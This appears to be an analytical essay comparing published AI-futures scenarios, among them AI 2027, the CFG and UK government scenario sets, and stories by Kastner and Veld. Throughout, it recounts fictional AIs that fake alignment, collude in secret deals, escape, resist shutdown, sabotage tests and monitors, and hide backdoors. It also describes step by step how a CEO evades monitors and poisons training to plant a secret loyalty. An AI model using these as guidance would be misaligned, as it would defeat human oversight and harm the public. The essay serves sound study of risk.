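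AIs take on larger roles over the next few months. At a summit in June, some American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, the Chinese delegates have laptops connected to DeepCent-2, and the AIs steer the talks on both sides. AI also runs the robot factories, as in the race ending, and the Pentagon gets the first robots. By October, copies of Safer-4 inside the government help to approve new medicines and manage job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced.

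In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The release shows how an AI can be perfectly aligned with the people who control it and still manipulate everyone else for them.

### The bargain of July 2028

China never develops an equivalent of Safer-2. Its leaders suspect that their AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without losing ground, so they order DeepCent to use an alignment method that is expected to be quick and reduce performance only slightly. DeepCent has even less expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August. The method seems plausible to everyone in the room, and DeepCent adopts it.

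In June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably only pretending to be aligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. It does agree to tests designed by Safer-4 and built and run by older Chinese models, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the datacentres where the tests took place, but the conversation makes no progress.

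The next month, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, in a way it could deny if anyone told the Chinese government. It admits that it is completely misaligned and would betray the Chinese population for resources in space. Because Safer-4 is more powerful, it would be free to do as it likes on Earth and would get the rights to most of the resources in space, while DeepCent-2 would get the rest. DeepCent-2 would even help overthrow the Chinese government for a few percent more.

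The two countries' AIs don't trust each other, so they rely on the same self-enforcing treaty as in the race ending, with Consensus-1 replacing them both. The public version is a peace treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want, but the same mechanism secretly enforces the AIs' real bargain.

DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the public treaty, while Safer-4 accurately reports the whole conversation to the White House. In the race ending, both governments sign a treaty without knowing what their AIs have agreed. Here the American leaders know the real terms and could reject them, which makes their approval meaningful. But their knowledge depends entirely on Safer-4, because DeepCent-2 made its offer in hints that people can't interpret. A misaligned Safer-4 could have given them an equally convincing false report. The White House might try to warn China by telling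 the truth under a lie detector, but the Chinese wouldn't trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged a Chinese one.

The treaty is also the hardest handoff to reverse in this ending. Consensus-1 must put the treaty ahead of any later order and any attempt to retrain it, so a government that changed its mind would have to overcome resistance from its own infrastructure. The White House knowingly accepts this. The American public welcomes the treaty without knowing its secret terms, and the Chinese leaders' own AI deceives them.

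China's leaders learn around 2030 that their AI systems are working against them, when the systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress large pro-democracy protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. The American and Chinese AIs had planned this for years. Similar things happen elsewhere, until most countries belong to a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously controlled by America. People who gained power and people who lost it would probably disagree about whether this counts as humans keeping control.

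### Safeguards inside the Committee

After the merger, the Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Some of them fantasise about taking over the world. A few insiders could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them alone, a danger that is the main subject of a later scenario. In November 2027 nobody tries, because some members have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A plot would also be hard to hide while people can read the AI's thoughts, since they could detect a secret loyalty the same way they detect a misaligned goal. People lose much of this protection in February, when they move to Safer-3.

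The Committee also adopts formal rules. Changes to the Spec need the full Committee's approval, and the Committee's joint orders outrank those of any one leader. The Spec prohibits the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, apart from consumers' private data, and can use AI assistants to search them. If a member asked Safer-3 for help in getting rid of a colleague, that colleague could see the request.

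These rules protect Committee members well against each other but do much less to protect people outside the Committee, who can't read the logs or vote on the Spec. The rules would allow a plot that all the members agreed on.

Before the 2028 presidential election, the Committee has to decide who can use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The opposition has few supporters on the Committee, but the members give both major parties the same access. Some do it out of principle, and there is also an implied threat that somebody would tell the press if they didn't. If Safer-4 writes speeches for one candidate, it also writes them for the other. If it advises the president on handling a crisis, the opponent can get the same advice.

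The vice president is far behind in March but five points ahead by September, and wins the election easily. The main reason is the treaty with China, which the opponent can't match even with an equally good speechwriter. The secret effort to make people like AI probably helps the governing party too, although *AI 2027* doesn't make that connection. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the vice president mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. The opponent wants Congress to take over, and the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow.

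### Would the Committee give up its power?

Elected politicians have formal authority after 2028, but the Committee controls the AIs that run the army, the economy and much of the government. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect this arrangement to last. By then AI is so cheap that ordinary people could use it to find out who really runs the country, and they would demand that power return to democratic institutions. The Committee would have to give up its control or use the AIs to end democracy. The notes to *AI 2027* describe both outcomes as plausible.

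The Committee might share its power because some members want to and can make the others go along. If others plotted against democracy, these members could alert Congress or the press. Congress would be helpless against a united Committee backed by every AI. But if the Committee were divided, neither faction could use the AIs for its own ends, and some members wouldn't want to defend a plot in public. Control might then pass to Congress, which is larger and so would probably include more people who care about those outside the group. From there it might pass to the public.

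This argument depends heavily on the size of the group. If one powerful person in ten would expose a plot, a committee of 10 has a 65% chance of including at least one such person, and a committee of 20 has an 88% chance. Real plotters would have better odds than this, since they choose whom to tell and could first remove the people they don't trust.

The Committee might also keep its power, because some of its members are ambitious and have no moral objection to doing so. Others may have broken the law on their way up and fear what a superintelligent AI would find if someone else controlled it. Seizing power would also be easier than ever, because the AI could suggest a nonviolent plan with a very low risk of failure, perhaps one that kept elections but managed public opinion so well that the Committee always got its way. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes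 refuse orders. Loyal AIs in those jobs would not refuse, so the Committee could probably make its rule permanent.

The notes suggest that the members would have settled this struggle among themselves back in 2028, because Safer-4 could already predict it. By 2030 they probably know whether their power is secure, even if nobody outside the committee does. In either case, most people live very well, with a generous basic income and a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

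### How much luck this ending needs

The scenario's notes call its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic and describe the ending as a best guess at how people could muddle through, with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and virtuous people who win their power struggles. The team doesn't endorse many of the choices in the ending, but it thinks the Committee is right to slow down. It published the ending partly to provoke more optimistic people into writing down their own plans, because it believes Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like this. In 2025, Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ending was a "terrifying path". A year later, Rodriguez and Cox summed up the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

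Harms finds the ending even less realistic than AI 2027's team does. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he writes that it contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and calls it an exercise in hope, which he considers worthwhile as long as readers recognise it as one. When the repair begins, Agent-4 is still inside OpenBrain's datacentres, where the company can lock its memory and question its copies. Harms expects Agent-4 to have escaped by then, in which case these measures would not stop it.

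Harms also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of the AI they have, and wouldn't see why they needed a fundamentally different kind of mind. This objection is persuasive because the Committee does roughly that in the race ending. But the vote is close in both endings, so a little more fear or public pressure could plausibly change the result.

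Harms also finds the politics too calm. With the government this deeply involved in AI, Harms expects a bitterly partisan election in which the president might use AI to stay in office. Harms also sees little to stop the arrangement from breaking apart over fears of oligarchy or claims that owning AIs is slavery. The scenario's safeguard is a Committee whose members watch each other. This may deter a plotter who fears exposure, but probably not a president willing to break the rules openly.

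Harms's last major objection is to slowing down alone. A country that went back to weaker models would fall behind, and if both countries paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere. Harms thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to arrange. In the story, OpenBrain survives its unilateral slowdown because it can take over its competitors' computing power, an advantage it can use only once. The *AI 2027* team doesn't recommend relying on this either. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team's July 2026 proposal calls for a deal between all the major powers. Larsen wants the development that takes about a year in these stories to take perhaps a decade.

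## Planning scenarios from institutes and governments: partial handoff or none

Between July 2025 and June 2026, two institutes and the British government each published a set of contrasting AI scenarios. AI clearly takes over the most important decisions in only three of the 17 endings. In most of the others, people hand over less because the AI isn't reliable enough, the law requires a person, a treaty restricts the strongest systems, or developers deliberately build AI that doesn't act on its own.

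### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its futures

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major policy decisions. It kept nine, trying to avoid any that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. It dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. None of the nine covers how much authority people give to AI or whether they could take it back.

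CFG discarded some combinations of factors, including an American-Chinese arms race without AI that can greatly speed up AI research. It reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such rapid gains. Discarding that combination excludes at least one plausible route to a handoff. In the short war story by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, commanders automate retaliation because warning times have shrunk, and nothing in the plot requires AI that does research.

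The five remaining scenarios differ mainly on two axes, which CFG describes as fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development. In the fast scenarios, automated research leads to general-purpose agents that work on their own. In the gradual ones, progress levels off and companies sell narrower products. Each scenario has two endings.

### Four scenarios with some limit on AI's authority

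In "The Plateau", companies run short of good training data in 2026, and investors lose interest. AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. In the calmer ending, doctors use AI for diagnosis but learn to cross-check it. AI remains a tool because it isn't reliable enough for anything more. In reality, progress had not levelled off by early 2026, though it still could later. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

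In the other ending, one last enormous training run succeeds. A competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research collective breaks the released model's safeguards. Nobody has put an AI in charge of anything important, but the downloaded copies can't be recalled.

"Big AI" depicts capable AI agents that still make serious mistakes, so people oversee them. In one ending, the agents do about 40% of the cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. In the other, the three companies that dominate the market threaten to pull out of Europe over a data protection law, and the European Union backs down. Governments keep formal authority, but the companies increasingly decide what governments can regulate. A rule requiring human approval of AI decisions wouldn't help, because humans at the companies are the ones deciding.

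In "Diplomacy", a public scare limits AI's authority. An AI agent called Nova, released in 2027, copies itself to rented servers after a user demands quick profits from cryptocurrency. It makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before its developer and the authorities shut it down. In 2029 another company warns that its safeguards detect only 95% of attempts to trick its newest model into breaking safety rules, and that a single success could help terrorists build a bioweapon.

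The United States and China then agree not to release stronger models, but both continue to develop them in private. The agreement therefore limits what the public can hand over to AI but leaves companies free to automate research, which is where the handoff in AI 2027 begins. In the better ending, researchers learn to detect deception, and a treaty licenses companies to build AI up to a capability limit. Member countries review the limit every year and can raise it only by a supermajority. In the worse ending, alignment lags behind. By 2031 a company can run tens of thousands of AI scientists at about fifty times human speed, and the US president approves a year-long trial on isolated government computers. China does the same within days.

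"Arms Race" depicts militaries delegating the most to AI. By 2028, commanders in wargames approve AI simulations instead of planning operations themselves. In the ending called "Hot War", China invades Taiwan, automated systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, and military leaders leave more and more to AI. People still make the biggest decisions. China's president orders strikes on American data centres, and the United States threatens to treat any further strikes as a nuclear first strike. In the other ending, a nuclear standoff is followed by a truce with outside auditors at data centres and chip factories, but neither side completely trusts the checks.

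### The take-off scenario

In the "Take-off" scenario from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), nothing stops the handoff, which is described in more detail than any other in the three sets. Companies automate their own research because they expect competitors to do it anyway. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, but total progress is only 1.5 times faster because computing power limits the number of experiments. The formula from AI 2027 also gives 1.5 (½ × 2 + ½ × 1). By summer 2028, the leading American company, FrontierAI, has almost fully automated its research with a collective of agents called Pantheon.

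Pantheon gains influence by adapting its arguments to each listener. It might give a sceptical mathematician a proof that uses their favourite technique. Senior engineers defer to it, and the chief executive starts asking it for advice on strategy. Employees who have raised doubts about the AI's honesty receive poor performance reviews or have their security clearances delayed. When the American president asks FrontierAI to release Pantheon to the public, the chief executive refuses until Pantheon argues for the release, so the AI helps to decide how much of the world will depend on it.

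Companies that adopt Pantheon or its Chinese rival quickly outpace the rest. In 2029 people still overrule these systems because they believe they know better. By 2030 most have learned that the AI is nearly always right, and the leaders of many organisations do little except approve its recommendations.

The two endings diverge only after this point. In "The Cognitive Revolution", AI makes people healthier and richer and regularly consults them, but it doesn't act only in their interest. Many AIs have developed a drive to solve mathematical problems, for example, and sometimes use resources that people want for something else. By 2032 the world slows down to consider what future it wants. The story doesn't establish whether people could insist on the slowdown if the AIs disagreed.

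In "Loss of Control", most of the advanced AIs have been misaligned all along, each in its own way. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within a day, and their replacements all want more robot factories. The AIs then build a joint successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, much like Consensus-1 in AI 2027. The successor keeps the remaining humans comfortable in enclaves that they may not leave.

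Someone living in 2030 would find it very hard to tell which ending was coming, because in both endings people approve nearly everything and the AI appears to behave well. The resemblance to AI 2027 shouldn't count as independent confirmation of either story, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts CFG consulted.

### The British government's futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in 2025, used scenarios developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the final five.

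The 2026 update scores each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job displacement and global cooperation. The adoption score covers authority, because it includes the autonomy people grant to AI, but it combines this with how widely people use AI. "Transformation Economy" gets a 5 for adoption and "Take-Off" only a 4, although AI has far more power over people in "Take-Off".

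The Government Office for Science expects AI to operate with more autonomy by 2030, probably even if technical progress slows. It cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the institute found a growing number of new finance interfaces that let AI transfer assets and make trades rather than only read and analyse data.

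| Scenario | Business | Government and public services | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Staff manage several agents and check on them periodically | Public opposition deters some uses in health, education and justice | People stay in the loop for most uses |
| Open Frontier | Agents often get significant access and autonomy | Cultural expectations deter some sensitive uses | People stay in the loop, but selecting targets often takes seconds |
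| Augmented Growth | People direct teams of agents and review their work | AI improves diagnosis and treatment plans | International rules require a person for most uses, but compliance is hard to confirm |
| Transformation Economy | Agents complete whole projects, and people approve the strategy | AI transforms services while tax revenue falls | Many countries depend on foreign technology |
| Take-Off | People approve almost everything, often without fully understanding it | AI has significant control over critical systems | Automated decisions could escalate a conflict |

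"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" have the same capability score, but people delegate much more to AI in the second. This fits Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. In "Augmented Growth", laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved. The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its outlook to 2040 that these limits may not last. A shortage of computing power, for example, protects human jobs only until companies build enough data centres.

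In the Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario, AI generally does what its operators intend. People have the final say on strategy but overrule the AI less and less, and the Office expects them to become "increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. Better safety could speed this up, because organisations are likely to give secure AI more access and less supervision. In "Take-Off", organisations give insecure AI similar freedom because they fear losing the race and the AI hides its goals.

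The phrase "in the loop" is also less reassuring than it sounds. The British scenarios define it as meaningful human oversight or decision-making authority. In "Open Frontier", a commander could presumably still spend an hour checking a target that AI selected in seconds, but that would lose most of the advantage of using AI. Under fire, many commanders would probably approve the target without that check.

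### Keeping AI as a tool

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that run to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both after interviewing experts. The institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions.

In the "Tool AI" pathway, developers build powerful systems that have little ability to act on their own but are meant to provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. A tool might design a drug, for instance, but a scientist would have to decide whether to make it. People could still follow the AI's advice automatically, even though it can't carry out its own decisions. In AI 2027's race ending, officials come to depend on Agent-5 largely because its advice works.

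The other pathway is called d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Buterin, who argued for better defences in response to AI 2027, was one of the people interviewed. This pathway keeps decisions with people by spreading technology among many communities and helping them protect themselves. One example is a local power network that normally earns money by serving the main grid but can disconnect and run alone if the grid fails. A community that can manage without a large system can more easily refuse its terms. A drawback noted in the scenario is that rich communities could afford much better backup than poor ones.

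Readers of the Foresight Institute's announcement questioned whether people would choose these futures. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. One reader was surprised, because only one of 39 votes in their own Effective Altruism Forum survey had supported banning AI agents. A member of the project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution to give society time to prepare for AGI. They might have answered differently if asked about a permanent limit.

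Someone still has to enforce an interim limit while agents become more profitable. The growing number of finance tools that let AI trade suggests many customers want AI to act for them. The project's team also saw incentives and liability as matters to test, and discussed both on a podcast with Anthony Aguirre, a contributor.

The same reader doubted some of the economics of d/acc, pointing out that batteries are far too expensive to store several days of power and that indoor farms with artificial light are inefficient. Most communities will probably choose dependence if independence costs much more. The pathway addresses this by having local systems pay for themselves, for example by selling battery capacity to the grid.

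Tool AI also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens. The reader liked this idea because ownership could let people without wages keep some influence. That would help the people in Laine's story, who lose their leverage when nobody needs their work. But dividends alone provide only income, so citizens would also need a say in how the funds vote their shares.

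### A set of futures and a single path

AI 2027 assumes that automating research leads to superintelligence within about a year, that one company is ahead, and that training gives its AI the wrong goals. A set of scenarios can vary these assumptions. In the two middle British scenarios, AI automates much of AI research, but shortages of computing power and data reduce the returns, and there is no intelligence explosion by 2030.

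This breadth helps planners test a policy, such as a government rule that a person must approve every important decision made by AI. The rule would change little in "Slow Burn", where organisations already closely restrict AI, and it would reinforce existing practice in "Augmented Growth". In "Transformation Economy" people would comply but rarely reject a decision, and in "Take-Off" they would approve plans they couldn't follow. In "Hot War" the military would probably ignore the rule because human decisions are too slow. A planner who read only one of these scenarios could easily miss that the rule works best where AI has the least power.

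The broader scenarios give less causal detail. The Government Office for Science explains in a sentence that race pressures and the system's deception led people to dismiss safety concerns. It mentions a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but it doesn't say who dismissed the concerns or how they reached that decision. AI 2027 also has a leaked memo, but it includes a committee and a 6–4 vote, so critics like Harms can argue that a particular step wouldn't happen. Such detail doesn't make a scenario more accurate, but it makes mistakes easier to find. The scenario by Özcan and colleagues falls somewhere in between. It includes a whistleblower and a chief executive who changes his mind, but it doesn't say who could still have stopped Pantheon in 2030.

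### Is an irreversible handoff visible?

The British scenarios end in 2030, and the AI in "Take-Off" becomes superhuman only in 2029. That leaves about a year for people to hand over authority, discover a problem and try to reverse the decision. The possibility of AI causing an existential catastrophe appears mainly in the brief outlook to 2040. A set of scenarios can include an irreversible handoff, but it needs to cover a longer period, as CFG's "Loss of Control" does by continuing to 2196.

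The recommended uses of the British set also assume that people can change course. Officials are supposed to choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, and the real world may move from one scenario to another. A country in "Transformation Economy" could perhaps still bring back human managers, though it would lose a lot by doing so, while in "Take-Off" the AI might prevent it.

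Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted three of the scenarios and extended them further into the future. It examined the health service's readiness, its dependence on foreign suppliers, and the effects on patients, staff and equality. The published account doesn't cover whether doctors could resume making a decision after years of leaving it to AI. To find out, the department would need to know how many staff could still do the work unaided and how long it would take to train more.

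## Scenarios of late 2025 and early 2026 that change one assumption

Three stories from September 2025 to early 2026 begin much as *AI 2027* does, with a company that relies on AI for research, and then change a major assumption. In the first, the AI is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive. In the second, several companies are nearly level. In the third, an AI becomes dangerous overnight without setting off any alarm. The AI Futures Project released the first two as variations on *AI 2027*, its own forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the third for a book with its own argument, so it differs from *AI 2027* in more than one way.

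### An AI loyal to one person

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner (2025) assumes that alignment works, so OpenBrain's AIs end up with the goals their developers give them. Kastner also assumes that checking an AI's goals is harder than setting them, so nobody notices when someone sets the wrong ones. These assumptions are in tension, as Kastner admits, because a developer who can't check an AI's goals can't easily know that the training worked. The story also requires a company with a clear lead and a chief executive who wants power.

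Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, that means an overall chance of 1% to 10%.

The path diverges from AI 2027 in August 2027, shortly before Agent-4 is ready. The chief executive expects the government to start paying attention to AI and push him aside. He wants the company's AIs to be secretly loyal to him, but he lacks the technical skill and doesn't dare ask an engineer to help with something close to treason. Instead, he asks a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations.

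Agent-3 already does most of the research, so few people would notice anything odd. The main obstacle is a set of AI monitors, which look for spies, hackers and misbehaving AIs and report to human staff. The chief executive gets past them in four steps:

1. During July he quietly collects administrative permissions.
2. He asks a few submissive employees for the remaining access, telling them it is for a secret investigation into insider threats. OpenBrain has just discovered Chinese spies, so they believe him.
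3. With some monitors and logs switched off, his copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's AIs on alignment data they have corrupted.
4. Agent-4 comes into use. It appears to follow the Spec, but its real goal is to serve the chief executive.

One person can do this only because OpenBrain has already handed its research to AI. Earlier, he would have needed engineers to help, and any of them could have refused or reported him.

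Kastner describes two other methods. The chief executive could edit the internal Spec so that conflicts between its rules are resolved in his favour, and publish only a summary that leaves this out. Or he could use subliminal learning, an effect researchers have found in real models. A "teacher" model can pass some of its preferences to a "student" through seemingly unrelated data if both come from the same base model. Nobody knows whether the effect is strong enough to instil a lasting loyalty.

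### Oversight that comes too late

Later in 2027 the president creates an Oversight Committee, as in AI 2027. The Committee takes away the chief executive's special access and makes decisions by vote. The chief executive loses much of his formal authority, but the AI that carries out the Committee's decisions already works for him. When some members consider seizing more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 also passes its loyalty to Agent-5.

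In early 2028 the government merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and get permission to inspect Agent-5 with their own AIs, which are three to six months behind. Agent-5 recognises the tests, can hide its workings from weaker AIs, and can hack the testing equipment. The tests find no problems, but the rivals' leaders still aren't convinced. Officials attribute their doubts to envy, which is part of the reason.

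From then on, everyone who relies on Agent-5 helps its owner. It writes speeches for ambitious people and advises them, but it does this better for the chief executive and his allies, and it subtly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It also runs or writes the algorithms of most social media sites, which favour good news about him. The military is reluctant to connect Agent-5 to its weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AIs for them, and Agent-5 hides weaknesses in the code.

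The AI adviser in this scenario secretly works for somebody else, so equal access to it doesn't protect the opposition. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, equal access gives the opposition some protection.

An ally of the chief executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive could probably use the hidden weaknesses to stage a coup but doesn't need to. China wants to divide the Earth and space into spheres of influence, and its diplomats settle the terms with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands. The result is peace and prosperity under one man, who controls at least the American part of space. Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could easily be much worse and could include genocide.

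### Would a secret loyalty be enough?

In the LessWrong discussion of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, one reader doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage could improve the chief executive's odds of ruling the world by more than a factor of ten. That would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance to about 1%, and reaching 50% would require multiplying the odds by about another 100. The reader added that TikTok had probably never been able to put a strongly pro-Chinese candidate in power, and that the losers would notice a large shift.

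Kastner replied that Agent-5 knows what each person wants and can coordinate its influence on all of them, and that the chief executive starts out powerful and famous. Another reader pointed out that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics. The sceptic then agreed that an AI with that much skill would more likely than not succeed. So the plot depends on how good AI can become at politics within a year or so, which nobody has measured.

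A more troubling objection for a would-be dictator is that Agent-4 has to learn to smuggle goals past the company's monitors to pass on a secret loyalty, and it could use that skill for any goals, including its own. Kastner notes that an AI serving the chief executive would look the same from outside as one using him until it no longer needs him. The chief executive would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, which might deter some people.

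Kastner thinks a worried government could prevent this kind of plot more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It could require companies to be open early on, monitor every employee in ways that even the chief executive can't switch off, and ban internal models that never refuse requests. Kastner also expects easy alignment to raise the risk of a human takeover, though it would lower the risk of an AI one. If alignment is hard, a government-led slowdown would bring officials into the company before anyone could corrupt the training.

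### Three American companies a month apart

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. Veld also lets Agent-4 resist shutdown and makes alignment slightly easier, the government more competent and AI more persuasive, so the scenario doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry.

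The scenario departs from AI 2027 in the first months of 2027. The companies need customers and investors, so they release powerful models that OpenBrain would otherwise have kept to itself. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medicine. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive care patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the risk of an overdose but did not report it.

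The deaths lead to protests, and Congress orders the companies to give the government their models for testing. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its computing power from 4% to 9%. Elaris had put off using neuralese because it made bad behaviour harder to catch, but NeuroMorph's research then helps it build an AI that reasons in neuralese and is still aligned.

| AI | Who runs it | What it wants | Its share of space in the final deal |
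|---|---|---|---|
| Elara-3 | Elaris Labs | To serve its developers and later the American government | 25%, held for the United States and its allies |
| Agent-4 | OpenBrain, then other governments | Power and resources for its own goals | 25% |
| Deep-2 | DeepCent, in China | Power and resources for different goals of its own | 50% |

In September, Agent-4 predicts that OpenBrain may shut it down. It helps run the company's cybersecurity, so it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, already handles that company's security and chooses its experiments. Deep-1 is also misaligned, and the two AIs agree to work together. Neither could seize power without the other. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both are soon running throughout DeepCent's research, and Deep-1 uses Agent-4's knowledge to become the much stronger Deep-2.

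The president knows nothing of this and, after someone leaks a memo about Agent-4, orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has deleted the worst evidence and draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3, so the scientists can only conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The president shuts it down.

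In AI 2027, similar doubts lead to a 6–4 vote that could go either way. In this scenario, a competitor's AI is nearly as good and looks safer, so the government gives up much less by shutting Agent-4 down. The inspection also comes early enough to help, whereas in Kastner's story the rivals inspect an AI that is far ahead of theirs and already runs the data centres.

### Governments take in a fugitive AI

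One of DeepCent's copies of Agent-4 escapes before DeepCent freezes them as a precaution. On 5 November it publishes itself wherever it can and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that they can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time.

The United States threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4. It offers the others a share of 15% of its AI computing power and access to Elara-3 if they let inspectors into their data centres. Its closest allies also get limited votes on the Oversight Committee. But more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, don't want to depend on America, so they start by giving Agent-4 unimportant tasks.

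Agent-4 then creates demand for its help by secretly aiding criminals and terrorists. Governments that let it assist their police see crime fall. As tension with America grows, many countries put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles. In other countries, it hacks into military software. Each government could still switch off its own copy, but would lose part of its defences in the middle of a crisis.

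In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war unless America stops developing AI. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threat, but Elara-3 dissuades them, arguing that the AIs behind it don't fear retaliation as people do.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and Elara-3 will soon be far ahead of them. So they contact it directly and offer to leave the Earth alone in exchange for three-quarters of space. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The other governments hear only about a public treaty limiting AI. A new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce both agreements, as in AI 2027.

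Anyone who valued every galaxy equally would prefer a 90% chance of winning all of space to a guaranteed quarter. With those odds, the deal makes sense only if a quarter is nearly as good as the whole, or if the deaths in a war would matter more than the extra galaxies. Veld explains it in much this way. Elara-3 wants to avoid a war and is as cautious as the people it represents, while the other two AIs will gamble.

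The treaty is also painful on Earth. For the first few months of 2028, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut high-speed cables in the rest. Tamper-resistant devices that monitor the chips then allow data centres to reopen gradually, while factories take most of the year to make enough chips that run only Consensus-1. Later, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, and an American-led world government replaces them.

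### When rivalry between AIs helps

In Veld's story, rivalry between AIs protects people only because one of the strongest AIs is aligned, people recognise this in time, and America has enough computing power to put that AI ahead. Rivalry between Agent-4 and Deep-1, which are both misaligned, doesn't protect people because the two join forces almost as soon as they meet.

Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, but also that at least one builds a misaligned AI. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI and otherwise builds a misaligned one. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 30% to 66%, and of at least one misaligned AI from 70% to 97%. Companies that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would shrink the benefit of having more of them.

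The outcome then depends on whether aligned or misaligned AI has the advantage. An aligned AI is telling the truth about itself and can get people's help, while a misaligned one doesn't have to ask permission or obey the law, and can attack wherever attack is easier than defence. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

Kokotajlo found the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar events often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought America might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. He also conceded that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown too meekly in AI 2027's slowdown ending, a point close to Harms's objection.

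Readers on the AI Futures Project's blog raised other doubts. One expected the public to forget four hospital deaths within days and guessed that changing policy would take about 10,000 deaths. Veld answered that job losses also alarm people in the story and that the most drastic steps come from the White House, but gave the reader's view a lot of weight. Another reader asked how the two AIs could prove their strength to Elara-3 without revealing their hidden weapons. Veld replied that the AIs would attack at once if the talks failed, so the warning would come too late to be of much use.

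Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which Consensus-1 protected many nations' interests, and ran into problems with both. Veld wasn't sure whether these problems reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

### An AI that no alarm catches

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell the third story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable and runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable works better with more chips and thinks in lists of numbers rather than words. It produces more than a trillion of these lists during the run. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in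 If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

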